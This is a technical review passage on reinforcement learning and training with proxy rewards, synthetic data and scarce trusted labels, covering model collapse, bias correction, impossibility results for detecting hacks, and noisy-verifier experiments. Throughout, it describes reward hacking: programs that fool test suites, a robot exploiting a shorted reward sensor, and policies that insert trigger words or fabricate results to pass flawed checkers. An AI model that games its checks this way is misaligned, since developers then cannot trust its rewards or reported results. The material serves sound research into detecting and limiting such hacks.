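Several groups have trained models on mixtures of real data and *synthetic data*, usually examples produced by another model. Some counted every example equally and varied the share of real ones, while others varied the weight given to real examples. The difference matters because, when every example counts equally, each added synthetic example reduces the real data's influence.

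Two image studies illustrate the difference. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) varied the share of real images by testing thirty ratios of real to synthetic. With real images alone, the model's count was off by 1.069 branches on average. Adding seven synthetic images per real one reduced this to 0.988, but beyond about 22 per real one, the model did worse than with none. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) fixed the weight instead. The researchers trained object detectors by drawing each example from the real pool with a probability of one half, regardless of how many images each pool held. Performance kept improving as they added synthetic images. Both results fit the grading example, in which extra proxy labels eventually hurt a pooled estimate but not one with a suitable fixed weight.

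Jain and colleagues varied the weight at several dataset sizes. In one experiment, they trained classifiers to tell positive IMDB film reviews from negative ones, using Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the cheaper substitute, or *surrogate*, data. At the best weight, training on both sources worked better than training on either alone, and more data of either kind always helped. When all reviews counted equally, adding surrogate reviews sometimes increased the error. They also found that surrogate data can help even when it has little to do with the task. CIFAR-100 photographs helped train a CIFAR-10 classifier, although the two collections share no images or classes. They attribute this to regularisation, in which the extra data stops the model from fitting the noise in a small sample.

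The paper gives two ways to choose the weight. The first is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out real data. This works well, but the paper's film-review experiments held out 10,000 real reviews, more than anyone short of trusted labels is likely to have. The second is to train on different amounts of each source separately, fit a curve to each set of results, and use a formula to predict the error of any mixture. The formula resembles the one for two averages, with one term for the surrogate data's lasting bias and another for noise. Its predictions matched most of the paper's measurements, including on gene-expression data from cancer patients.

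Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds much less hopeful. They warn that even 1% of synthetic data can cause *model collapse*, by which they mean that adding more training data eventually stops improving the model. In their main analysis, they varied the share. For linear regression with many more examples than parameters, the test error is approximately

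σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the noise in the labels, d the number of parameters, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² the average squared difference between the synthetic answers and the right ones. The first term disappears as the dataset grows, and the second doesn't.

The size of that second term depends heavily on p. If c² is 1, a synthetic share of 1% leaves an error floor of only 0.0001. If σ² is also 1, the noise doesn't fall to that level until the developer has 10,000 examples per parameter. At a synthetic share of 90%, the floor is 0.81. "Collapse" at 1% therefore means that the error eventually stops falling, possibly at a very low level. In oversight, the less reliable data makes up nearly all of the total, so the floor is a serious problem.

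Dohmatob and colleagues then varied the weight and again found a U-shaped error. As the number of examples per parameter grew, the best weight for the synthetic data approached zero, so they concluded that weighting doesn't prevent collapse. Jain and colleagues had shown that, for estimating an average, the right weight always beats using real data alone. The two results are compatible because Dohmatob and colleagues let the real data grow without limit along with the synthetic data. Weighting is most useful when trusted labels are scarce. In the grading example, having 10,000 expert grades instead of 100 would raise the best trusted weight from 0.50 to 0.99, and the proxy would reduce the error by only about 1%.

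Later experiments with language models only partly support the collapse prediction. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, varying the synthetic share of the data from 0 to 100%. When the synthetic text was web pages rephrased by another model, the best share was about 30%. With a one-third share and large amounts of data, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster than on web text alone. Synthetic textbooks were less useful. Their best share was often below 5% for smaller models and datasets, and training on them alone gave clearly worse results. Kang and colleagues see the textbook results as consistent with model collapse and the rephrasing results as evidence against it.

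Their "natural" data was unfiltered web text, however, and they tested the models on text from other collections. Neither training source was a trusted sample of the test data, and mixing two sources with different biases can reduce the overall bias, so 30% is a poor guide to how much proxy reward a developer should use.

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, studied a setting closer to the oversight problem. On eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets, they replaced varying shares of the human-written training examples with synthetic ones, keeping the total fixed and without reweighting the examples. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. Adding as few as 125 human examples improved a model trained on synthetic data. On the WANLI dataset, 200 extra human examples helped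 as much as more than 17,000 extra synthetic ones.

The two-average formula would not predict this. If human examples make up 10% of a pooled estimate, 90% of the bias remains, and the squared bias falls by only 19%. One likely reason for the difference is that a classifier doesn't have to compress everything into one number. It can learn patterns from human examples that the synthetic data lacks, without contradicting what it learned from the synthetic data. A hack does involve a contradiction, because the proxy and the trusted check give opposite verdicts on the same output. Ashok and May's result is therefore encouraging about gaps in the proxy's coverage, but less so about hacks. Their 10% can also be a fair number of labels, such as 500 in a training set of 5,000 examples.

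The weight also matters when a model is trained on its own output. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), each round of training combines a fresh batch of real data with an equally large batch generated by the previous round's model. The best long-run weight for the real data here is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.62.

The two-average formula gives the same number. Let v be the variance of an average from one real batch and e the model's squared error once it has settled. The average from the synthetic batch has a squared error of v + e, because its own sampling noise adds to the error it inherits from the model. Putting v + e in place of u + b² gives w = (v + e)/(2v + e). The combined error at the best weight is wv, which must equal e once the model has settled. Substituting e = wv gives w² + w − 1 = 0, so w is about 0.62. The settled error is then 38% lower than with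 the real batch alone. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) extends the analysis to regression models with more parameters than examples and finds that the best real weight is never below one half. Both results require new real data in every round, as much as there is synthetic data.

### Subtracting the bias instead of averaging it in

However well the developer chooses the weight, an average still includes some of the proxy's bias. The developer can avoid this if the expert grades answers that the automatic grader has also graded:

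1. Average the automatic grades on the 10,000 answers.
2. On the 100 answers with both grades, subtract each expert grade from the automatic one and average the differences. This estimates the bias.
3. Subtract the estimated bias from the first average.

The bias cancels whatever its size, leaving only noise. If the difference between the two grades has a variance of 0.2 across answers, and the 100 answers are separate from the 10,000, the squared error is 0.0001 + 0.2/100 = 0.0021, compared with 0.0050 for the best weighted average. With expert grades alone, the developer would need about 476 of them to reach 0.0021.

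The improvement comes from having two grades for each answer. A poor answer tends to get a low grade from both graders, so subtracting one grade from the other removes most of the variation between answers. Statisticians call a proxy grade used this way a *control variate*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the idea in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a machine-learning model's predictions as the proxy. As *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the method, a researcher first analyses the unlabelled data using the predictions, then corrects the resulting bias with a *rectifier* estimated from the labelled data.

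How well the method works depends on how closely the two grades are correlated. When the correlation is 0.9, the variance of their difference is 0.2. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises to 1 and the error to 0.0101, so the proxy no longer helps. At lower correlations, it makes the estimate worse. The developer can fix this by using only part of the correction, adding to the expert's average k times the difference between the automatic grader's average on the 10,000 answers and its average on the 100. Setting k to 1 gives the original method. When k is close to the correlation, the error is 0.0020 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.0075 at 0.5. A later version of prediction-powered inference, PPI++, estimates a suitable k from the data.

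The same calculation works for a test suite. Suppose again that a short suite accepts 4,000 of 10,000 programs, that 400 of those are hacks, and that the developer can run at most 200 trusted checks. The true share of correct programs is 36%. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of five ways to estimate it.

| Method | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Short suite alone | 4.0 |
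| Trusted checks alone, on random programs | 3.4 |
| Best weighted average of the two | 2.6 |
| Short suite minus measured bias, checks on random programs | 1.4 |
| Short suite minus measured bias, checks on accepted programs only | 0.8 |

The last method does best because it checks only accepted programs. Its standard error is two points for the hack rate among accepted programs but only 0.8 points for the overall rate, because accepted programs are 40% of the total.

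Measuring a bias is also safer than assuming one. Language models that judge text often favour long answers, so a developer might remove the effect of length from their scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. The longer summaries were in fact better, and removing the effect of length lowered the judge's success at picking the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43. A developer can avoid this harm by comparing the judge's scores with a few trusted judgements, which show whether the correction is appropriate.

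A measured bias can go out of date, just as the error rates in a corruption matrix do. Suppose the policy learns to write answers that the automatic grader overrates by 0.3 points instead of 0.1. A developer who keeps the trusted weight at one half now has a squared error of 0.025, more than twice that of trusted grades alone. Subtracting the old bias estimate gives an even larger error, about 0.042. If the expert grades 100 of the new answers to re-estimate the bias, the error returns to 0.0021, provided that the difference between the expert's and the grader's scores varies no more than before.

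Even with an accurate estimate of the average bias, the developer doesn't know which rewards are wrong. In GRPO, subtracting 0.1 from every reward leaves every advantage unchanged. To change what the policy learns, the correction has to lower the rewards of hacks relative to those of correct outputs. One way to do this is inverse-propensity weighting, which corrects the rewards of audited outputs and scales up those corrections to account for the unaudited ones.

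## How little trusted feedback can suffice in principle?

A handful of trusted labels can be enough, as long as something connects the labeled outputs to the unlabeled ones. Moya and colleagues proved in September 2026 that with no trusted labels and no outside knowledge of which outputs are correct, a developer can't reliably detect hacks, identify them, or guarantee fewer of them without losing correct outputs, even with a complete record of training.

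### No trusted labels

The proof assumes that the checker accepts every correct output, so any rejected output is wrong and the only uncertainty is which accepted outputs are hacks. The training record can include every prompt, output and reward, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at every step, but it contains no other information about correctness.

Suppose that a policy writes program A in 30% of its attempts at a problem and program B in 20%, and that the checker accepts only these two programs. Both may be correct, or only A, or only B. If we ran the training in each of these three cases with the same random seed, the policy would start out the same and write the same programs, and the checker would run the same tests and give the same rewards. Those rewards would lead to the same update, so the policies would match at every step and the three training records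 would be identical.

An alarm that depends only on the record therefore goes off as often when B is a hack as when there are no hacks, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help the developer find them. A monitor that labels B a hack is right if only A is correct and wrong if only B is correct. Its error rates in those two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

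The developer also can't use the record to steer training safely. Suppose a correction raises A to 35% of outputs and lowers B to 15%. If B is the hack, this removes a quarter of the hacks. If A is the hack, hacks become more common and correct programs rarer. Lowering both A and B would reduce hacks in either case, but it would also reduce correct programs. To cut hacks without losing correct programs, the correction would have to target a different output in each world, which it can't do because it depends on the record, and the record is the same in both.

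This limit also applies to a common safeguard, a penalty on the policy's distance from its starting model. In the idealised training that Moya and colleagues analyse, the hack rate can move by at most √(K/2), where K is the policy's KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much their output distributions differ. K is at most (1 − p)/β, where p is the initial acceptance rate and β is the weight of the penalty. If the checker accepts half of the initial outputs, a β of 25 guarantees that the hack rate stays within ten percentage points of its starting value, but a β of 0.1 gives no guarantee. The penalty can also bring hacks back if the policy has come to favour correct outputs over hacks more than the starting model did, because it pulls the policy towards that model.

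These results rule out guarantees that hold in every possible world. A monitor can still work well on a particular task, and developers often know things that aren't in the record. For example, a developer may know that a program that exits early with a success code is never a solution, which rules out every world in which it is one. The limit still holds if the checker sometimes rejects correct outputs, because that only adds more possible worlds.

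A trusted check of B would distinguish the world in which only A is correct from the world in which only B is. But if the correctness of one output tells us nothing about the others, k accepted outputs can be correct or incorrect in 2ᵏ ways, and each check only halves that number, so the developer would have to check all k. Trusted feedback can be sparse only when checking one output also gives information about others. Moya and colleagues' audit-based correction relies on such a connection when it misses some hacks.

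### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) earlier used a similar argument about an agent that moves between states and observes a reward in each, which may differ from the true reward. In one example, a household robot receives the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because its reward sensor short-circuits there.

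Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.7 for baking cakes, while the true rewards might be 0 and 0.7. In a second world, every true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, so the true rewards are 1 and 0.3, but the sensor's faults also change so that the robot observes the same rewards as before. It therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its average true rewards in the two add up to 1. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward. They prove that if every pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

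Even a strict limit on the amount of corruption may not help. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half of the potentially corrupt states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. With 100 potentially corrupt states, the agent's worst-case regret is still 0.99 out of a possible 1. After visiting every state, the agent settles on the one that looks best, but its observations are also consistent with a world in which that state is the worst and one that looked worst is the best.

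This result applies to agents that treat the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues hoped that this approach would keep a cleaning robot from hiding a mess under the rug. Everitt and colleagues show that this approach isn't enough unless the agent also has evidence from outside the corrupt states.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other reading to check a false one against. If a robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, a supervisor in the lab could still evaluate that state without relying on the sensor. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward in a finite time if, for each state, it can get a reading from somewhere known to be safe. It can also do so if it gets readings of each state from more than 2q places and at most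 q of them are corrupt, because most of the readings are then correct.

The number of trusted readings is finite, so their share of a long training run can approach zero. But without the vote, the agent needs at least one trusted reading for every state. A language model can produce far more outputs than anyone could check, so its developer needs labels that also provide information about unchecked outputs.

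An agent can limit its regret without the labels if few enough states are corrupt and high true rewards are common enough. In *quantilisation*, the agent chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and high true rewards are as common as in the environments above, its regret is at most 0.06. If 10% are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.53. Quantilisation limits regret by spreading the choice evenly over many high-scoring states, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do.

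### Choosing from a short list

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked how much a few verified examples can help when most of a dataset is bad. In their *semi-verified* model, a fraction α of the data comes from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, including data that an adversary chose after seeing the good part. The learner also has a few points verified to come from the distribution of interest.

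Suppose 10,000 crowdworkers each rate the same 1,000 outputs, but only 10% are honest. Honest ratings of an output vary independently around its true value with a standard deviation of σ. Dishonest workers do little damage if their ratings are close to the honest ones, and they form separate clusters if their ratings are very different. At worst, they form nine clusters that are each as large and consistent as the honest one. No algorithm could then identify the honest cluster, but an algorithm could return the averages of all ten. This is *list-decodable learning*, in which the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

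For estimating averages, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of roughly 1/α answers is enough. The good data must have limited variance in every direction, and the dataset must contain at least d/α points, where d is the number of quantities to estimate. Here that means 10,000 workers. Leaving out constants, the best answer on the list lies within

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the truth. This is a distance of 5.5σ across all 1,000 outputs, or a typical error of 0.17σ per output. Without the crowd, the developer would have to average the ratings of about 33 verified workers to do as well. If at least 51% of the data is good, the list needs only one answer, and the developer doesn't need any verified data.

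Picking the right answer from the list takes far fewer verified workers. To choose between two widely separated answers, the developer checks which one a verified worker's ratings are closer to. Only the ratings' variation along the line between the two answers matters, and its standard deviation is at most σ, however many outputs there are. Using more verified workers makes a wrong choice exponentially less likely, so the number required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Going from ten answers to a thousand roughly triples the number of workers needed. In some problems, a single verified point is enough.

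The drawback is that the final answer can be no more accurate than the best one on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the semi-verified methods built on them also had large errors. Other researchers had posed the open question of how accurate semi-verified methods can be.

A test suite is harder to correct than a crowd because it is a single rater, with no honest group to find. The developer would have to treat each output and its verdict as a data point and learn a rule that predicts which outputs are correct. The guarantee is much weaker here. In Charikar and colleagues' example of linear classification, the bound on the extra loss is of order 1/√α, which is at least 1, ignoring constants. A classifier that always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.69, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Many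 independently written checkers would be closer to the crowdworker example.

### When a biased proxy saves trusted labels

A proxy can be wrong about nearly everything and still be useful if its mistakes are consistent. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza et al., 2024) gives conditions under which plentiful proxy preferences provably reduce the number of trusted ones needed. In the paper's example, two patients describe the same morning headaches in different words, and a student doctor and an experienced doctor both recognise the same complaint. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, but the experienced doctor knows that headaches after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test. If students already sort patients into the right groups, the experienced doctor only needs to correct the treatment for each group.

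Zhu and colleagues set out four conditions that are together sufficient. The table compares the policy the proxy preferences would produce with the one trusted preferences would produce.

| Condition | What it requires | An example that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared distinctions | The proxy policy responds identically to two prompts exactly when the trusted policy does | Raters with no medical training treat all headaches alike |
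| Available responses | Every pattern of responses in the trusted policy also occurs somewhere in the proxy policy | Students never order blood tests for anyone |
| Few dimensions | A small number of quantities, D, is enough to describe the proxy policy's responses | Responses vary in thousands of unrelated ways |
| Smooth correction | Prompts with similar responses under the proxy policy have fairly similar ones under the trusted policy | An adversarial rater gives nearly the same advice to patients who need rest and patients who need surgery |

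When all four conditions hold, the developer can train in two stages. The developer first uses the proxy preferences to train a model in which one part reduces each prompt to a few quantities and a second part turns them into a response. The developer then freezes this model and uses the trusted preferences to train a small adapter between the two parts that corrects the quantities.

A flawed test suite can easily violate the first condition. Suppose one problem asks for a function that rounds halves up, and another asks for one that rounds halves to the nearest even number. If neither suite tests a half, both suites accept both functions. If the starting model also writes the two functions equally often for each problem, the ideal proxy-trained policy will too. The frozen model may then give the adapter the same input for both problems. If it does, no number of trusted labels can teach the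 adapter to answer them differently. The developer would have to retrain the frozen parts on trusted data, which would lose much of the saving.

In the slides for the 2025 conference version, Zhu and colleagues relax this condition by letting the proxy distinguish prompts that the expert treats alike, though it still can't merge prompts that the expert distinguishes. Their example of a suitable proxy is a flattened copy of the trusted policy, with its log-probabilities divided by 5. If the trusted policy gives three responses probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the proxy gives them about 49%, 31% and 20%. The proxy still ranks the responses correctly, so its errors don't encourage reward hacking.

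The saving comes from needing to learn only D quantities. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of trusted comparisons that guarantees an error below ε is

(D/ε²) × (c√D/ε)ᴰ

where c depends on how smooth the policies are. Without the proxy, D becomes the dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompts, which can be far larger. Because D is in the exponent, reducing it lowers the bound enormously.

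Even so, the bound is too loose to use for planning. With an ε of 0.1 and every smoothness constant set to 1, the full formula gives about 660,000 trusted comparisons when D is 1, and 2.7 billion when D is 2. These numbers are sufficient, but the real requirement could be much lower. The analysis also assumes that the model has already learned its shared parts perfectly from the proxy data.

### Why there is no universal percentage

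These results concern the number of trusted labels, which can be almost any percentage of the total. Suppose again that a short test suite accepts 4,000 programs, 400 of which are hacks. If the developer knows that one of 1,000 rules identifies every hack, about ten well-chosen checks can find that rule, because each check can eliminate half of the remaining rules. If each hack is an unrelated bug, the developer has to check all 4,000 programs. The required audit rate is 0.25% in the first case and 100% in the second, although the proxy has the same error rate in both.

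Even the favourable case is harder when the policy is still learning, because it can find a trick that none of the 1,000 rules describes. The guarantees for semi-verified learning and for useful proxies apply to fixed distributions. Zhu and colleagues, for example, assume that the preferences compare outputs from the starting model.

The developer also has to see a new hack before learning to recognise it. If the hack makes up one in 1,000 accepted outputs, the developer needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After training has raised its share to one in ten, 29 checks are enough, but by then the proxy has already rewarded the hack many times.

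## How much reward error can reinforcement learning absorb?

Reinforcement learning can absorb a lot of random error. As long as the proxy accepts correct outputs more often than incorrect ones, the policy usually keeps improving, though more slowly. The effects of exploitable errors are much less predictable. In one experiment, a checker with a single learnable flaw cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a leaky test suite made almost no difference to what the model learned.

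### How random errors weaken the signal

The effect of random errors depends on Youden's index, J, which is the rate at which a checker accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect outputs at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts incorrect outputs at a higher rate. The checker in the earlier example, which accepts 90% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones, has a J of 0.5.

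Let r be an output's true reward, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and let f be the rate at which the checker accepts incorrect outputs. An incorrect output earns f on average and a correct one earns f + J, so in both cases the average proxy reward is

f + Jr

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If m is the share of the group that is correct, that average is f + Jm, and the expected advantage is

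J(r − m)

The f cancels, which leaves J times the advantage a perfect checker would give. In a group of one correct program and three incorrect ones, a perfect checker gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. With a J of 0.5, the average advantages are +0.375 and −0.125. The correct program still gets the higher advantage on average, but any single verdict may be wrong, so the policy needs more samples to average out the errors.

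This result is exact when training only subtracts the average reward. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor. If the policy solves a problem half of the time, the same checker leaves about 52% of the signal in a large group. If the policy solves it 5% of the time, only 22% remains. With a perfect checker, the division would greatly enlarge the advantages of those rare successes, but false acceptances increase the standard deviation and remove most of that boost. Random errors of this kind therefore weaken the signal most on hard problems.

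### The boundary at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO as a competition between correct and incorrect answers to a prompt. In the simplest version, the share of correct answers, c, changes at a rate proportional to

Jc²(1 − c)²/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, c rises towards 1. If J is 0, c stays where it is, and if J is negative, c falls towards 0. Noise changes how fast the policy gets there but not where it ends up, and halving J roughly doubles the training time. A policy that never samples a correct answer stays at zero however good the checker is.

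Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts of the test suites. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
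| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was 0 and collapsed when J was just below 0. The collapse was more severe than we would expect from such a slightly negative J. Rad and colleagues think that a failing policy may write answers that exceed the length limit. Training scores those answers as zero, which would push J down further.

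The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up. In the same theory, they wouldn't catch up under a KL penalty, because the penalty's pull towards the starting model balances the reward's pull at a point that depends on J. Random errors therefore lower the final accuracy as well.

The two checkers with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, and the one that accepted wrong programs did worse. Dividing by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference. For a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, in groups of eight, the checker whose only error is rejecting correct programs leaves a signal about 25% stronger than the one whose only error is accepting incorrect ones. For a problem that the policy solves 87% of the time, the checker that accepts incorrect programs leaves the stronger signal. False acceptances aren't always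 more harmful in practice either. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false rejections more damaging on grade-school mathematics problems, as Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*.

### What random trusted checks add

Suppose that a developer replaces the proxy's verdict with a trusted one on a random fraction p of outputs. J is 1 on the checked outputs and unchanged on the rest, so overall it becomes

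J′ = p + (1 − p)J

If J is −0.2, J′ is 1.2p − 0.2, which is positive only if p exceeds one sixth, so a developer who checks fewer than about 17% of the outputs is still training the policy to get worse.

| Proxy's J | Trusted fraction needed for a positive J′ | J′ with 10% checked |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | More than 1/3 | −0.35 |
| −0.2 | More than 1/6 | −0.08 |
| 0 | Any | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.55 |

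Barely clearing the threshold isn't much use. With a J of −0.2 and 20% of outputs checked, J′ is 0.04, so training would take about 25 times as long as with a perfect checker. It would be better to discard the proxy and train only on the checked outputs, which would give an average signal of 0.20 per generated output. Reversing the proxy's verdicts would be better still, raising its J to +0.2 and J′ to 0.36.

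To do that, the developer only has to know that J is negative, which a modest number of checks would show. If half of a random sample of 200 outputs is correct, the standard error of J is about 0.07. So when errors are random, a few hundred trusted labels may be more useful for measuring the proxy than as rewards. When J is already positive, random checks mainly save time. Raising J from 0.5 to 0.55 shortens training by about 9%.

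### Correcting rewards for a known error rate

A developer who knows the error rates can also correct the rewards, as CleanRM corrects labels, by subtracting f from each reward and dividing the result by J. The corrected rewards then average exactly 1 for correct programs and 0 for incorrect ones.

In GRPO, this correction only rescales the advantages. If J is 0.5 and the checker accepts two of four programs, the advantages change from +0.5 and −0.5 to +1 and −1, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate. Egashira and colleagues make this point about a correction that Cai, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, even the doubling disappears. Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that this is why Cai and colleagues apply their correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards, as do El Mansouri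 and colleagues in a similar method.

Gold loss correction helped image classifiers considerably because a classifier needs accurate probabilities, and noisy labels distort them. A policy learns from differences between rewards, and uniform errors shrink those differences without reordering the rewards on average. The correction can still help when the scale of the reward matters, for instance if a KL penalty would otherwise outweigh a weakened reward. It can also help when error rates vary. If J is 0.9 on algebra problems and 0.3 on geometry problems, dividing by J restores the geometry problems' share of the training signal, though it also magnifies their noise.

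Reported gains from correcting reward errors vary widely. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimated how often a rule-based checker rejected correct answers by having a small model recheck about 10% of its rejections. When the false rejections depended on an answer's format, the corrected policy scored 31.2, versus 20.4 without correction. With ordinary checkers, their methods added 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics, using error rates they estimated from labelled examples. Neither group tested its method on errors that a policy could exploit.

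### How much noise have models tolerated?

If a checker reverses each verdict with probability x, J is 1 − 2x, so in theory a policy can learn at any flip rate below 50%. Lv, Xie and colleagues came close to that limit in 2025. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv's team reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, rewarding wrong answers to those questions instead of right ones. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. At 50%, it failed to learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where J is 0.4 and learning should in theory only be slower.

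The model's existing abilities may explain much of this difference. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, trained models from the same two families on random rewards, which carry no information about correctness. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 40.8% to 57.5% on MATH-500, more than half of its gain with correct rewards, which raised its score to 71.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 32.5% to 26.8%, although correct rewards raised its score to 38.6%. On logic puzzles that Qwen could rarely solve at first, random rewards raised its score from 1.5% to 10.2%, and correct rewards raised it to 42.6%.

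Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance for noise therefore probably comes from ability that almost any training brings out. Memorisation may also contribute. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. Wu and colleagues doubt that memorisation is the main cause, because random rewards also helped on some tasks that showed no sign of contamination. The evidence on noise relies heavily on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use one.

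Tolerance also depends on how errors are distributed within a group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, and it scored 89.0% with clean rewards. When they flipped every test result for a whole group, flip rates of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and a rate of 30% lowered it by two. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. These estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. Flipping the results for individual programs or individual tests lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.6 points at a rate of only 10%, measured by the best score in each run. These last figures cover two models, with one or two noisy runs per setting.

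At the same flip rate, flipping the rewards of whole groups and flipping each program's reward independently give the same J. A whole-group flip reverses every advantage in the group, but the unflipped groups outweigh the flipped ones. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages stay at zero after the flip. For example, if all eight programs in a group are wrong and fail every test, the flip gives each of them a reward of 1, and no program gains an advantage. If each program instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, at least one of the eight gets a false pass 57% of the time, and a lone false pass gets a large advantage. These advantages average out over many groups, but they make each update noisier.

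Other researchers reached much more pessimistic conclusions. Zhu and Kang (2026) call noisy data "destructive" in their title. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced entries in the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the entries replaced and 9.8 points lower with all of them replaced. The 9.8-point loss isn't for pure noise, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. El Mansouri and colleagues used independent random flips and found losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

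These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew new reward flips each time a problem came up, so the errors could cancel. Zhu and Kang's answer key rewarded the same mistake every time, one the model already tended to make. Averaging cannot remove that error, and Cai and colleagues' correction failed on it even with the true noise rates. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed time with a KL penalty, and random errors should lower the final score under those conditions. They also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring it recovered about six points.

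### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

When a language model does the checking, its mistakes are rarely random. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's true score peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 87.1%. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in several ways, so the cause of the difference isn't certain.

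Egashira and colleagues isolated the cause by deliberately building flawed checkers. One accepted sums that were nearly correct, and another accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports final accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

The policy learned a different way of answering for each word. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. With "python", it wrote Python-like code, which it couldn't run, and made up the result instead of solving the problem.

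Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, the average advantage that outputs containing it would have under an accurate checker. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out, but those with a positive one could also spread, because the policy learned them alongside correct answers. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, just as the models had dropped an answer format that the checker rejected.

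The developer could not have foreseen the problem with "python" from J. The checker never rejected a correct answer, so J could not fall below 0, and under the theory of random errors, accuracy should not decline. But that theory assumes that all incorrect answers are equally likely to pass. Suppose a policy gets 20% of its sums right and 2% of its wrong answers contain the trigger. J is 0.98, which is almost perfect. Yet an answer with the trigger always passes, while an ordinary attempt passes only 20% of the time, so the policy gets more reward by using the trigger more often.

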